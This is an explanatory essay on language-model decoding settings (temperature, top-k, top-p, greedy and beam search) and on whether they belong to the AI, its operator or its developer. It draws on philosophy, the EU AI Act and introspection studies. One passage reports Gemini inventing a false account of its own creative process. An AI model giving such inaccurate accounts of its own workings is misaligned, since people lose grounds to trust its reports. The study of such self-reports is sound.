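# Whether decoding settings belong to the AI or to its operator

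## How a model's scores become text

A large language model is a computer program that takes in a text and calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is. A separate procedure, the decoder, uses these probabilities to choose one piece at a time until the reply is complete. The decoder has adjustable values called decoding settings, of which temperature is the best known. A low temperature keeps the reply close to the most probable wording, and raising it makes less probable words more likely to be chosen. The same model can therefore answer the same question differently under different settings. Its answers can also differ under identical settings, because most decoders choose partly at random.

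People disagree about whether this procedure belongs to the AI. On one view, the AI is the trained model, and whoever deploys the model adds the decoder as separate equipment. On another, the AI is the model and decoder together, since neither can produce a sentence without the other. A third view assigns the settings to the company that trained the model. If a chatbot gives a false answer one time in fifty, the view one takes affects whether that answer counts as something the AI said, an accident of the machinery around it, or the result of someone's choice of settings.

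### Tokens, logits and probabilities

Language models work with tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or single characters. A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can handle. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Each time the model runs, it produces one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary.

The network condenses the whole preceding text into one long list of numbers, and every token in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length. The last step of the calculation multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to give the token's logit (Aboulalaâ, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, 2026). Some descriptions, such as the one in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), also add a constant for each token. The same text and the same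 weights, which are the numbers that training fixes, produce the same logits, apart from small numerical differences between computers.

A logit can be any number, including a negative one, so logits are not yet probabilities. A function with the name softmax converts them. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

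Here z(i) is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Every token gets a probability above zero, and the probabilities add up to 1.

A toy model has only three tokens in its vocabulary. After the text "The lake is", it gives "cold" a logit of 2, "deep" a logit of 1 and "frozen" a logit of 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives 67% for "cold", 24% for "deep" and 9% for "frozen". Only the gaps between logits affect the percentages, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same result.

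A model that has learned only to predict text has learned which continuations are common, so, in Aboulalaâ's words, "high probability therefore means typical, not correct". The 9% for "frozen" estimates how often that word comes next in texts that begin this way, not how likely it is that a real lake is frozen.

### The loop

The decoder adds its chosen token to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. If the decoder chose "deep", the next set of logits depends on "The lake is deep", and the new word is input just like the words the user typed. Generation stops when the decoder selects a special end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a maximum length. A reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 runs of the model and 500 choices by the decoder.

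Under this loop, the probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated given the tokens before it. If the first token has probability 0.5 and the second then has probability 0.2, the two-token text has probability 0.1.

(Engineers also use "decoder" for a type of neural network, as when they describe most chatbots as "decoder-only" models. The decoder that matters here is the procedure that picks tokens.)

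### Temperature, top-k and top-p

Aboulalaâ splits decoding into two stages. The decoder first reshapes the probabilities, then draws one token from the result. Most of the familiar settings affect the reshaping.

Temperature, written T, divides every logit before the softmax:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

At T = 1 the logits stay the same. A lower T widens the gaps between logits, and a higher T narrows them. The table shows the results for the lake example, and its last column covers top-p, which is explained below. Some columns add up to 101 because of rounding.

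| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 1 with top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 2 | 87% | 67% | 51% | 73% |
| deep | 1 | 12% | 24% | 31% | 27% |
| frozen | 0 | 2% | 9% | 19% | 0% |

At T = 1, each token is 2.7 times as probable as the one below it. That ratio rises to 7.4 at T = 0.5 and falls to 1.6 at T = 2. Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens or removes one. As T approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1, and as T approaches infinity, all three probabilities approach one third. A temperature of exactly 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software that accepts the value skips the formula and picks the token with the highest logit.

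There is a reason for this particular formula. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, treat the decoder as choosing a whole set of probabilities before it chooses a token. The set should favour tokens with high logits, and it should also keep some spread. Entropy is a standard measure of spread: it is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens have equal shares. The softmax with temperature T turns out to be the unique set of probabilities that maximises

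average logit + T × entropy

The lake example shows this at T = 1. Putting everything on "cold" scores 2 + 0 = 2. Equal shares score 1 + 1.10 = 2.10. The softmax probabilities score 1.58 + 0.83 = 2.41, and no other division does better. At T = 0, spread doesn't count, so the best choice is to put everything on the top token. Ji and colleagues conclude that temperature sampling is more principled than its reputation as ad hoc tuning suggests. That seems right about the formula, but the derivation doesn't set the value of T, so somebody still has to choose how much weight to give spread.

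Temperature removes no tokens, so the model can still pick any of the tens of thousands in its vocabulary that make no sense at a given point. Each is very improbable, but together they may hold a few percent of the probability. Aboulalaâ calculates that if they hold 3% at each step, the chance of avoiding all of them over 500 tokens is 0.97 to the power 500, or about one in four million. Because each token becomes input for the next step, a single stray word can throw off everything after it.

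Top-k sampling chooses each token from only the k most probable candidates. Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018), in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, used it with k = 10 to generate stories and found it much more effective than beam search, a method that looks for the most probable text. The weakness of top-k is that k is fixed. Ten candidates are too many after "The capital of France is", where one is enough and the other nine are mostly errors, and too few after "The story begins with", where many more openings are reasonable.

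Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proposed top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, as a remedy. It works as follows:

- sort the tokens from most to least probable;
- keep the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p;
- set all other tokens to zero and divide the remaining probabilities by their sum.

With p = 0.9 and T = 1, "cold" alone reaches only 67%. Adding "deep" brings the total to 91%, which passes the 90% threshold, so "frozen" is dropped. Rescaling the remaining two to total 100% gives "cold" 73% and "deep" 27%. In GPT-2, the 2019 model that Holtzman and colleagues studied, the retained set usually had between one and a thousand members, depending on how open the continuation was.

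The order of the operations also matters, and by convention temperature comes first. At T = 2, "cold" and "deep" together reach only 81%, so a top-p of 0.9 keeps all three tokens and "frozen" has a 19% chance. If the decoder applied top-p first, "frozen" would be impossible and the other two would have probabilities of 62% and 38%. Two systems with the same weights, temperature and top-p can therefore behave differently because their software applies these steps in a different order, which no list of settings includes.

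Other reshaping rules go further and ban individual tokens or everything that would break a required format.

The software then picks a token at random, weighted by probability. Aboulalaâ compares this to a dart landing at random on a line of length 1, cut into pieces as long as the tokens' probabilities. In the lake example at T = 1, a random number up to 0.67 gives "cold", one between 0.67 and 0.91 gives "deep", and anything higher gives "frozen". An equivalent method, which suits graphics processors better, adds a particular kind of random noise to each logit (after division by T) and picks the token with the highest total. In both methods, all the information about lakes and language comes from the tokens' probabilities, not from the random numbers.

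A decoder that draws this way is a sampler. If it samples at T = 1 and excludes no tokens, it produces texts with exactly the frequencies that the model's probabilities imply. Every other setting changes these frequencies, including the settings that make the output more predictable.

### Greedy decoding and beam search

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step instead of sampling one. It does not always produce the most probable text, as a tree with two steps can show. People often assume otherwise because greedy decoding is the limit of sampling as the temperature approaches 0.

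Suppose the first token is either A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4. After A there are four possible continuations of 0.25 each. After B there are two, one of 0.9 and one of 0.1. Multiplying along the branches gives the probabilities of the complete sentences:

| First token | Second token | Probability of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.6) | any one of four (0.25 each) | 0.15 each |
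| B (0.4) | the likely one (0.9) | 0.36 |
| B (0.4) | the unlikely one (0.1) | 0.04 |

Greedy decoding picks A because 0.6 is more than 0.4. The four continuations of A are tied, so the software needs a rule for choosing among them, but any choice produces a sentence with a probability of 0.15. Another sentence is more than twice as probable, but greedy decoding misses it because it starts with B and the method does not revise earlier choices.

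Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial texts at each step. The number it keeps is called the beam width, and a width of 1 is greedy decoding. With a width of 2, it keeps both A and B after the first step. At the second step it extends each of them in every possible way, giving four candidates at 0.15, one at 0.36 and one at 0.04. It keeps the best two and finally returns the sentence at 0.36. A small width can be enough in practice. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), an early paper on neural machine translation, reports that a width of 2 provided most of the benefit.

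Beam search finds the best sentence here because the tree is tiny. In general it can miss the most probable text if the beginning of that text drops out of the beam at an early step. Checking every text is impossible in practice, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10 to the power 94 texts of 20 tokens. *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) cites a proof that exact search is NP-hard for recurrent networks, an older design, which means that nobody knows a fast method that always works. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) therefore classes greedy decoding as an approximate search for the most probable text.

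The search also favours short texts. Every further token multiplies the total by a number that is at most 1, so longer texts tend to score lower. A wider beam is more likely to find the short ones, as the tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) points out. The usual correction divides the sum of the tokens' log probabilities by the text's length raised to a power, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts between 0.6 and 1. This setting can change which text counts as "the most probable". A text of 5 tokens with a sum of −4 beats a text of 10 tokens with a sum of −6, but dividing each sum by the length (a power of 1) gives −0.8 and −0.6, so the longer text wins.

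On the same tree, sampling at T = 1 produces the sentence with probability 0.36 in 36% of cases, more often than any other. Lowering the temperature makes this sentence less frequent. Its share falls to about 30% at T = 0.5 and to zero at T = 0. Temperature acts on one token at a time, so lowering it strengthens A at the first step regardless of the probabilities of the tokens that follow.

How well the methods work depends on the task. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), reports that beam search suits translation and summarisation, where the input largely fixes the output, and is less suited to dialogue and stories. In the best-known illustration, from 2019, Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. With the same weights, beam search with a width of 32 got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican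 university, while sampling without any cut-off produced nonsense about Bolivian cattle. GPT-2 is a very weak model by present standards, so its failures are weak evidence of how often a current model would loop or ramble.

### Developer, operator and user

Three parties can influence the settings. The developer is the organisation that trains the model. The operator deploys it in a product or service, such as a bank that puts a chatbot on its website. The user is the person who types the question. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models uses nearly the same division between Anthropic, the operators who build on its programming interface, and the end users. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* names OpenAI, developers and users, but its "developers" are the people who build products with the model, so they correspond to operators here. One organisation can be both developer and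 operator, as when a company runs a public chatbot on its own model.

In early research, developer and operator were hardly separate roles. Fan and colleagues trained their own story models, chose k and tuned a temperature for each model. The roles separated when developers began to offer models to others, and the settings an operator could control then depended on how the developer offered the model.

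Some developers publish their models' weights for download. An operator who runs such a model on its own computers controls the whole decoder. The operator can set any temperature, use beam search, reverse the order of temperature and top-p, or write a new procedure. The developer may recommend values but cannot enforce them.

Other models run on the developer's computers and are available only through a programming interface. Operators could send a temperature, a top-p value and a maximum length with each request, but in 2026 several major developers withdrew the sampling settings from their newest models. The developer decided which settings existed, what range each had (temperature typically ran from 0 to 2) and the default used when a request left one out.

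Users of ordinary chat products mostly had no access to decoding settings. They could change the text they typed, and many products offered a button for a second reply, which was a new draw under the same settings. A user who called the programming interface directly, or ran a downloaded model at home, was their own operator.

### Part, control and responsibility

The decoder does not necessarily belong to whoever controls it. What it is part of, who sets it and who is responsible for the result are separate matters. A thermostat, for example, is part of a heating system even though the tenant sets it, and the landlord may have to pay if the boiler fails.

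The technical literature has terms for describing the decoder but leaves open whether it is part of the AI. Welleck and colleagues reserve "language model" for the probabilities that the weights define and use "generator" for the procedure that produces text from them. They list temperature among the generator's parameters, which puts it outside the model, but this doesn't settle whether "the AI" in ordinary speech means the model or the generator. Wang and colleagues call decoding "operationally part of generation" and distinguish it from training to define the scope of their survey. Neither group was trying to determine who or what is speaking.

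Who sets the decoder is a factual question, and the answer varies by product and year. A developer can fix a model's temperature when operators were free to change it the day before, without altering any of the model's weights. If control determined whether the decoder is part of the AI, this change would move the AI's boundary.

Responsibility for an error is a separate question from whether the decoder is part of the AI. Suppose the lake is not frozen, and an operator raises the sampling temperature from 1 to 2, which increases the chance that the system calls the lake frozen from 9% to 19%. Whether or not the decoder is part of the AI, the operator contributed to the increase, and the original 9% came from the weights and the standard setting. A user who walks onto the ice has seen only the sentence and can't tell which probability was behind it.

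## The view that the decoder is outside the AI

On this view, the AI is the trained weights and the probabilities they produce, and the decoder is a tool that someone applies to it. Most of the writers whose work supports the view were asking a different question, usually whether language models have minds. Their definitions and examples favor the view, but some of their conclusions count against it.

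### The model as a function

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, define a language model as a conditional probability distribution:

P(next token | all the tokens so far)

Other philosophical work uses much the same definition. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) defines the model as the abstract function given by an architecture (how the network's layers connect) and its weights. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) defines language modelling as learning a probability distribution over sequences of text, and describes generating text as something the network can do after training.

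In these terms, a chatbot combines two functions, the model f and the decoder d. Replacing d does not change f, so every text still gets the same probabilities. An operator can run a thousand conversations at a temperature of 0.2 and another thousand at 1.5 without changing any of the model's weights.

A model can also be used without a decoder. To test a model's grammar, linguists give it the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. A model that merely matched the verb to the nearest noun would favour "is". The linguists don't need to draw a token, so they can measure at least some of what the model has learned about language without running a decoder.

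Millière and Buckner warn that performance is only indirect evidence of competence, because factors unrelated to an ability can interfere with it. A defender of this view can count the decoder among those factors. When Holtzman and colleagues ran GPT-2 in 2019, it repeated a university's name under one decoder and produced rambling text about Bolivian cattle under another. Neither text fairly measures what the model's weights had learned about English.

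These arguments show that the decoder is not part of the function, which nobody disputes, but they don't show that the function is the whole AI. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, notes that people use "large language model" both for the bare model and for the whole system around it. He recommends distinguishing them, but a recommendation about words can't settle which one is the AI. The point about replacement is also weaker than it looks, because tyres are part of a car even though a mechanic can change them without altering the engine.

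A better argument is based on what makes one AI different from another. Suppose an operator keeps the temperature at 0.7 but swaps in another developer's weights. The system's knowledge, style and opinions may all change, and most people would say that a different AI is now answering. If the operator instead keeps the weights and raises the temperature to 0.9, most people would say that the same AI has become a little more varied. The sampler is also generic, since the same few lines of code work with any model and contain no facts about the world or rules of grammar. The weights therefore matter far more than the sampler in determining which AI it is. But tyres are generic too, and they are still part of a car, so the argument doesn't show that the sampler is outside the AI.

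### Names and releases

The way people name models fits this argument. "GPT-2" refers to a set of weights, and Holtzman and colleagues could attribute both of their strange texts to GPT-2 although the decoders differed. A developer that trains a model further usually gives the result a new name or version number, but an operator who halves the temperature does not. When a developer releases a model for download, the weights are the essential part.

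A model's knowledge is also fixed when its weights are trained, and no choice of sampler can update it. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot whose weights date from before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. Without access to newer information, it names France, the 2018 winners, as the current champions.

Product names work differently. "ChatGPT" refers to a service, and Beckmann and Butlin point out that a single conversation can involve several models, for example when the system switches between a standard model and a reasoning model (one that writes out its working before it answers). The user still sees only one name. Naming therefore supports the view for downloadable models, but a person who says "the AI told me" after using a chat service probably means the whole service, including its decoder.

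### Twenty questions

The most distinctive argument for this view comes from Shanahan and colleagues' role-play account. A chatbot's input begins with a text the user doesn't see, which sets up a conversation with a helpful assistant. The model continues this script, so they describe the chatbot as playing the assistant's part. Unlike an actor, though, the model has no single character fixed in advance. Every character that fits the text so far remains possible, some more probable than others. They call this range a superposition, a term from quantum physics. Each possible next token opens a branch, each branch divides again, and sampling follows a single path through the tree.

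They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it through yes-or-no questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it. A human player would choose something, say a piano, and answer every question with it in mind. The chatbot doesn't choose an object, but makes each answer fit the earlier ones, and every answer shrinks the set of objects that remain possible. When the person gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names one that fits all its answers. If the person then regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits just as well, which could not happen if it had settled on an object at the start.

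Suppose three objects still fit when the player gives up, and the model gives "piano" 50%, "wardrobe" 30% and "fridge" 20%, each as a single token. At a temperature of 1, two successive draws name different objects 62% of the time. At 0.5, they differ half the time. Greedy decoding produces "piano" every time, so a player who keeps pressing the button could conclude that the chatbot had been thinking of a piano from the beginning. The probabilities before decoding are the same in all three cases, so the appearance of a settled choice comes from the decoder. A defender of the view concludes that the choice doesn't belong to the AI.

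Shanahan and colleagues draw on *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. The essay compares the model to the laws of physics and the characters in its texts to things that happen under those laws. When a student fails an exam, the laws of physics govern every pen stroke, but nobody says that physics failed the exam. For language models, janus concludes only that a wrong answer shows how the model continues one particular text, and that the same model may answer correctly after a different prompt. But janus warns against concluding that knowledge belongs only to what the model simulates, because a model doesn't relate to its texts in quite the way that physics relates to the world.

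The twenty-questions example has limits, some of which Shanahan and colleagues point out. A chatbot could write down its object in a hidden monologue before the first question. A reasoning model could do this in its reasoning, provided that the software keeps the reasoning from one turn to the next. The written text, not the weights, would then fix the object, since the weights stay the same. The decoder would still have sampled the object, only earlier.

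The example also works best where many continuations are about equally good. If a model gives "Paris" a 99.9% probability as the capital of France, sampling will almost always produce that answer, and it would be odd to say that the sampler chose it. Shanahan and colleagues use the same regeneration test to distinguish two kinds of false statement. A chatbot that is making something up gives widely varying answers when asked again, while one that repeats an error stored in its weights gives nearly the same answer each time.

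Two further limits are more serious. First, the account is about base models, which have learned to predict text but have not had the further training that turns them into assistants. Nearly every chatbot in public use has had this training, and Shanahan and colleagues say its effect on their account is unclear. Second, they define the simulator as the base model *combined with* sampling and a suitable user interface. Their account supports the claim that sampling selects one continuation among many, but not the claim that this happens outside the AI. If anything, it suggests that sampling is part of the AI.

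### What the operator contributes

If the decoder is an instrument, whoever sets it helps produce the reply. A conductor who takes a symphony slowly shapes what the audience hears without changing the score, and an operator who chooses a temperature shapes every reply in a similar way.

How much the operator's choice of setting contributes to the output varies. In the lake example, the model gives "frozen" a probability of 9%. An operator with the weights could write a decoder that always picks the third most probable token, and the system would then call the lake frozen every time. On this view, it would be wrong to say that the AI believes the lake is frozen, or even that it tends to say so, because the operator made a 9% possibility certain. With "Paris" at 99.9%, by contrast, any ordinary setting would produce the same word, so the choice of setting contributes almost nothing.

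Sampling at a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded offers a baseline, because it draws each token with the probability the model gave it. A defender of the view can measure the operator's contribution as the distance from that baseline, which for the lake is the difference between 9% and 100%. The baseline is still a setting, though, and someone has to choose it. Another difficulty is that neither the AI nor the operator picks the word at the baseline. When "frozen" comes up, the model supplied the 9% probability, the operator supplied an unbiased draw, and chance determined the result.

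### What the user is talking to

The obvious objection is that people who ask chatbots questions get sentences back, not probability distributions. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that they are talking to a virtual entity tied to a particular conversation rather than to an abstract model.

Beckmann and Butlin report three reasons Chalmers gives for thinking that the model isn't what we talk to. The model is an abstract object that could exist without ever running on a computer, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single character fits it. Chalmers also requires that whatever we talk to process the inputs and produce the outputs, and a list of weights on a disk does neither.

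One reply accepts that the user doesn't talk to the model. *You've never talked to a language model* (2023) calls the model the author of a character. It points out that the model predicts both sides of the conversation, although the software lets it write only one. Two human chess players would be confused if someone turned the board round mid-game, but two chess programs would carry on with each other's pieces. It likewise makes no difference to a language model which speaker it continues, so it makes little sense to identify the model with one of them.

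Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, also separate the character from the model, though they take the character more seriously. They argue that it is plausible to credit characters with beliefs and desires, and that characters arise between the user and the model rather than inside the model. A defender can use this to argue that the user talks to a character, the AI is the model that simulates it, and the decoder belongs to neither. The character depends on the decoder, since there would be no conversation without one, but it also depends on the user, and that doesn't make the user part of the AI.

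Another reply keeps the decoder outside the AI without treating the AI as an abstract model. It draws on Beckmann and Butlin's own defence of conversation-sized minds. As the network processes each token, it stores intermediate results that later steps look up. Beckmann and Butlin call these links between steps attention streams, and argue that they connect the steps of a conversation much more richly than the written transcript does. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, predicting the next word at the 101st token draws on 64,000 such links, 8 in each of 80 layers for each of the 100 earlier tokens. All of them lie inside the network, and they work the same way whether the decoder picked a token or the user typed it.

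Someone who accepts Chalmers's three reasons can therefore identify the AI with the model as it runs in one conversation. This is a better position than identifying it with the weights alone, because the running model exists in the world, changes state during the conversation and has a single context. *The Artificial Self* argues that an AI's boundary can coherently be drawn in several places, including around the model, the instance or the persona, so it is reasonable to move from one to another. But the running model meets only half of Chalmers's requirement about inputs and outputs, because it processes the user's words but produces probabilities that something else has to turn into a reply.

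### Speaking without producing text

That gap leads to the harder objection that something which never produces text doesn't speak. Shanahan's strict definition of the model helps the view, but he also writes that the bare model is not a conversational agent by itself. He thinks crediting it with knowing facts about the world is a category mistake, like crediting an encyclopedia with beliefs. The idea that the whole system has beliefs at least makes sense to him, although he denies that a simple question-answering system has any. If saying something requires even the possibility of meaning it, Shanahan's argument supports treating the system, rather than the weights, as the speaker.

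A defender might compare the decoder to a speech synthesiser. A person who types words into a synthesiser still speaks, even though the device is not part of the person. The comparison fails because the person has already chosen the words and the synthesiser only makes them audible. A sampler selects each word at random from thousands of candidates, according to their probabilities. If a synthesiser picked at random among several words its user was considering, listeners would hesitate to call the result what the user said.

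The comparison between the sampler and a synthesiser works better when one continuation has nearly all the probability. If a model gives "Paris" 99.9%, the sampler decides little more than a synthesiser does. A defender of the view could say that the AI speaks in such cases and only supplies possibilities in the others, but then whether the AI has spoken would vary from word to word within a sentence.

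The consistent alternative is to accept that the AI doesn't speak at all. It assigns probabilities to words, and the operator's equipment turns them into sentences. If a chatbot wrongly calls the lake frozen, the AI hasn't said anything false. It gave "frozen" a 9% probability as the next word, which is different from estimating a 9% chance that the lake was frozen.

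## The view that the decoder is part of the system that speaks

Defenders of this view accept that a language model is a function from texts to probabilities, but they deny that such a function can answer a question. They hold that the system that speaks consists of the weights and the decoder together.

### No text without a decoder

Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*, write that neural language models are "not inherently generative". They mean only that a model scores tokens without choosing one. A defender of the view adds that speaking means producing words, and concludes that the weights alone don't speak.

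The decoder helps to select the words of a reply, so a new decoder can change "cold" to "frozen". A reply also requires electricity, but nobody counts the power station as part of the speaker, because a power cut stops the reply without changing its wording.

The decoder's influence on the words is strong enough for outsiders to measure. Ippolito and colleagues sent the same prompt to a system many times and looked only at the first word of each reply. For example, a model asked for a random capital letter might give all 26 letters about the same probability. If hundreds of replies contain only ten different letters, the decoder has probably removed the other sixteen.

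To estimate k in top-k sampling, they counted the different words a model produced for two prompts, one asking for random nouns and the other for random adverbs, and kept sampling until the two counts agreed. They tested the method on four open models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and Pythia families, setting k to random values between 1 and 500 so that they could check the estimates. The average error was between 0.9 and 2.3, depending on the model.

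Estimating top-p takes an extra step, because the number of words it keeps depends on how the model spreads its probability. The experimenters need a good estimate of the model's probabilities for a prompt, such as one that breaks off just before the name of a month. They count the different words that appear, then add up the probabilities of that many of the most likely words.

Comparing two prompts also shows which method a system uses. If one prompt has 13 plausible answers and another has 504, top-k with k = 10 produces ten different words for each. Top-p with p = 0.8 would produce 11 for the first and 404 for the second if all the answers were equally probable.

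Ippolito and colleagues then tried ChatGPT, whose settings they did not know. When they repeatedly asked it to roll a twenty-sided die, it gave only 14 of the 20 numbers. Bad luck is unlikely to explain this. They took 115 samples for one die prompt, and a given number has only a 0.3% chance of never appearing in 115 fair rolls. Using several versions of GPT-3 to approximate the underlying probabilities, they estimated p at 0.74 to 0.86 across four prompts, averaging 0.81. They could not check this estimate because the system was closed, and they did not recover a value of k for ChatGPT.

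A user who sees only 14 numbers can't tell whether the weights give the other six little probability or the decoder removes them. Ippolito and colleagues acknowledge that differences in training data could also skew the results. The user sees one system with one pattern of behaviour. This fits the view, but it reflects a limit on what users can know. Listeners often can't tell whether a politician or a speechwriter chose a phrase, though the two are different people. The experiment also counts slightly against the view, because anyone who knows the model's probabilities can separate the decoder's contribution from the model's.

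### The policy that acts

A more precise argument comes from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system tries actions and receives scores for the results. The system's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) includes the temperature in its definition of the policy, with the same formula as in the lake example. By that definition, the toy model follows one policy at T = 1 and another at T = 0.5. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) also includes the top-p cut-off in a policy. According to *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a set of personal reading notes, that model's training kept the top-p and top-k cut-offs used in sampling, so that the old and updated policies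 chose from the same tokens.

Defining policies this way is practical because training makes successful actions more probable and unsuccessful ones less so, and the calculation should use the probabilities with which the system actually acted. This calculation also ties a model to the temperature used in its training, which is why *MA-RLHF* (2024) sampled its test summaries at 0.8. The defender argues that if the speaker is whatever performs the acts of speech, then it is whatever has the policy, and the policy includes a temperature.

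*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses the word differently. It treats "model" and "policy" as interchangeable, equates the policy's probabilities with the output of the network's final softmax, and presents greedy decoding as one way to pick an action from them. In this usage, the decoder comes after the policy.

The mathematics is sometimes the same under either description. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) studies masks that restrict a learning system to relevant actions, in tasks where the actions are continuous quantities such as the angle of a steering wheel. A programmer can build the mask into the policy, so that the system selects only relevant actions, or into the environment, which then converts whatever the system selects into a relevant action. For one type of mask and one common training algorithm, the two designs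 produce the same updates. Top-p and token bans are also masks, though they restrict a list of separate options. The parallel suggests that we can't use the word "policy" to settle whether the decoder belongs to the speaker.

Test results and complaints about false answers concern the output text, which depends on both the weights and the decoder. If a test deducts a point for every claim that the lake is frozen, the same weights lose about twelve times as many points at T = 2 as at T = 0.5. Since the score describes the weights and decoder together, it is natural to say that the combination took the test.

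### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

Defenders of the view can also cite European law. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets separate duties for providers of AI models and providers of AI systems. Recital 97, in the Act's non-binding preamble, describes models as essential components of AI systems but not systems on their own, since a model needs "further components" to become one.

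This fits the claim that a model needs something more before anyone can talk to it, but it doesn't show that the decoder is one of the additions. The passage's only example is a user interface. Recital 99 describes large generative models as capable of "flexible generation of content", which suggests that a model in the Act's sense may already include whatever it needs to produce text.

In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish models from systems more exactly, after screening 896 academic papers and reviewing more than 80 policy and standards documents. They define a model as trained parameters together with their architecture. A system consists of one or more models, an interface, and the configuration that connects these and any other components. They put temperature outside the model because it has no trained parameters and can change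 after deployment, and they call it "not a component but a model setting".

Sun and colleagues' scheme supports the view in part. In a game-playing AI, they write, the model supplies a probability for each action and the surrounding system carries the action out, so the capacity to act lies in the system. A defender of the view would say the same about words. But Sun and colleagues deny that the temperature setting is a component of the system, although it could count as part of the configuration. Their list of classified items doesn't include the sampling code that uses the temperature, and a defender most needs to place that code inside the system.

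Sun and colleagues also report a change in how developers describe their products. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but has called such documents "system cards" since GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. They link the new name to products growing to include more than the model itself. Additions such as filters explain that growth better than decoders do, since GPT-3 already needed a decoder.

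Sun and colleagues hold that the boundary exists to assign duties and that lawmakers should revise it if it stops matching who controls what. One of their cases is AlienChat, a Chinese app. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted its two developers of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because parts of the surrounding system had elicited the behaviour. It did not need to decide whether the model or the whole app had produced the words.

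### Reporting one's own temperature

If a system could detect its own temperature, the setting would look more like one of its states, as hunger is a state of an animal, and less like a control that someone else operates. The standard design makes detection difficult because the network computes its logits before the decoder divides them by the temperature. Unless someone writes the value into the prompt, the network's only evidence of it is the words the decoder has already chosen.

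Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, argue that this can be enough. They call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They don't require consciousness or direct access to the state.

Comșa and Shanahan contrast two cases. In one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a poem about elephants and described its creative process, which supposedly included reading the poem aloud several times. The model had no means of doing that, and they attribute the description to imitation of human writers.

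In the other case, they used Gemini 1.0 Pro at a low temperature of 0.5 and a high one of 1.5. When they simply asked the model to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. They then told it to write a short sentence about elephants, reflect on the sentence, and end with HIGH or LOW. At the low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered LOW. At the high setting, it wrote about relentless hordes stampeding across flood plains for love and answered HIGH. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature influenced the style of the sentence, and the style led to the answer. They chose the examples to clarify a concept, not to measure accuracy, and they note that the model's judgement was sometimes wrong.

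Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reject the definition. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly report a fever, and a causal process links the fever to the report, but nobody would call this introspection. Song and colleagues therefore add the condition that the process must be more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

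They ran two studies in June 2025 with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first study repeated the elephant test with nine prompts. The requested sentence could be factual, "crazy" or neither, and its subject could be elephants, unicorns or murlocs, creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*. Each model answered every prompt three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, for 567 replies per model. The models nearly always answered HIGH after a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one, whatever the real temperature. Three of the four also answered HIGH more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

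The second study compared self-reports with outside judgements, using sentences written at temperatures of either 0.5 or below or 1.5 or above. In some trials, a model judged the temperature from the prompt and a sentence written by another model. In others, it read a sentence it had written earlier. Accuracy was no better than guessing in either kind of trial, and the original self-reports were no more accurate than another model's judgements.

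These results undermine the elephant example as evidence of reliable self-knowledge. They are weaker evidence about what a system could detect in principle, because the models were told to judge from the sentence, and a request for a crazy sentence can easily hide the effect of temperature. The models are also well behind those of 2026. Outsiders can still repeat the test on open-weight models, but not on hosted models whose developers have withdrawn the temperature setting.

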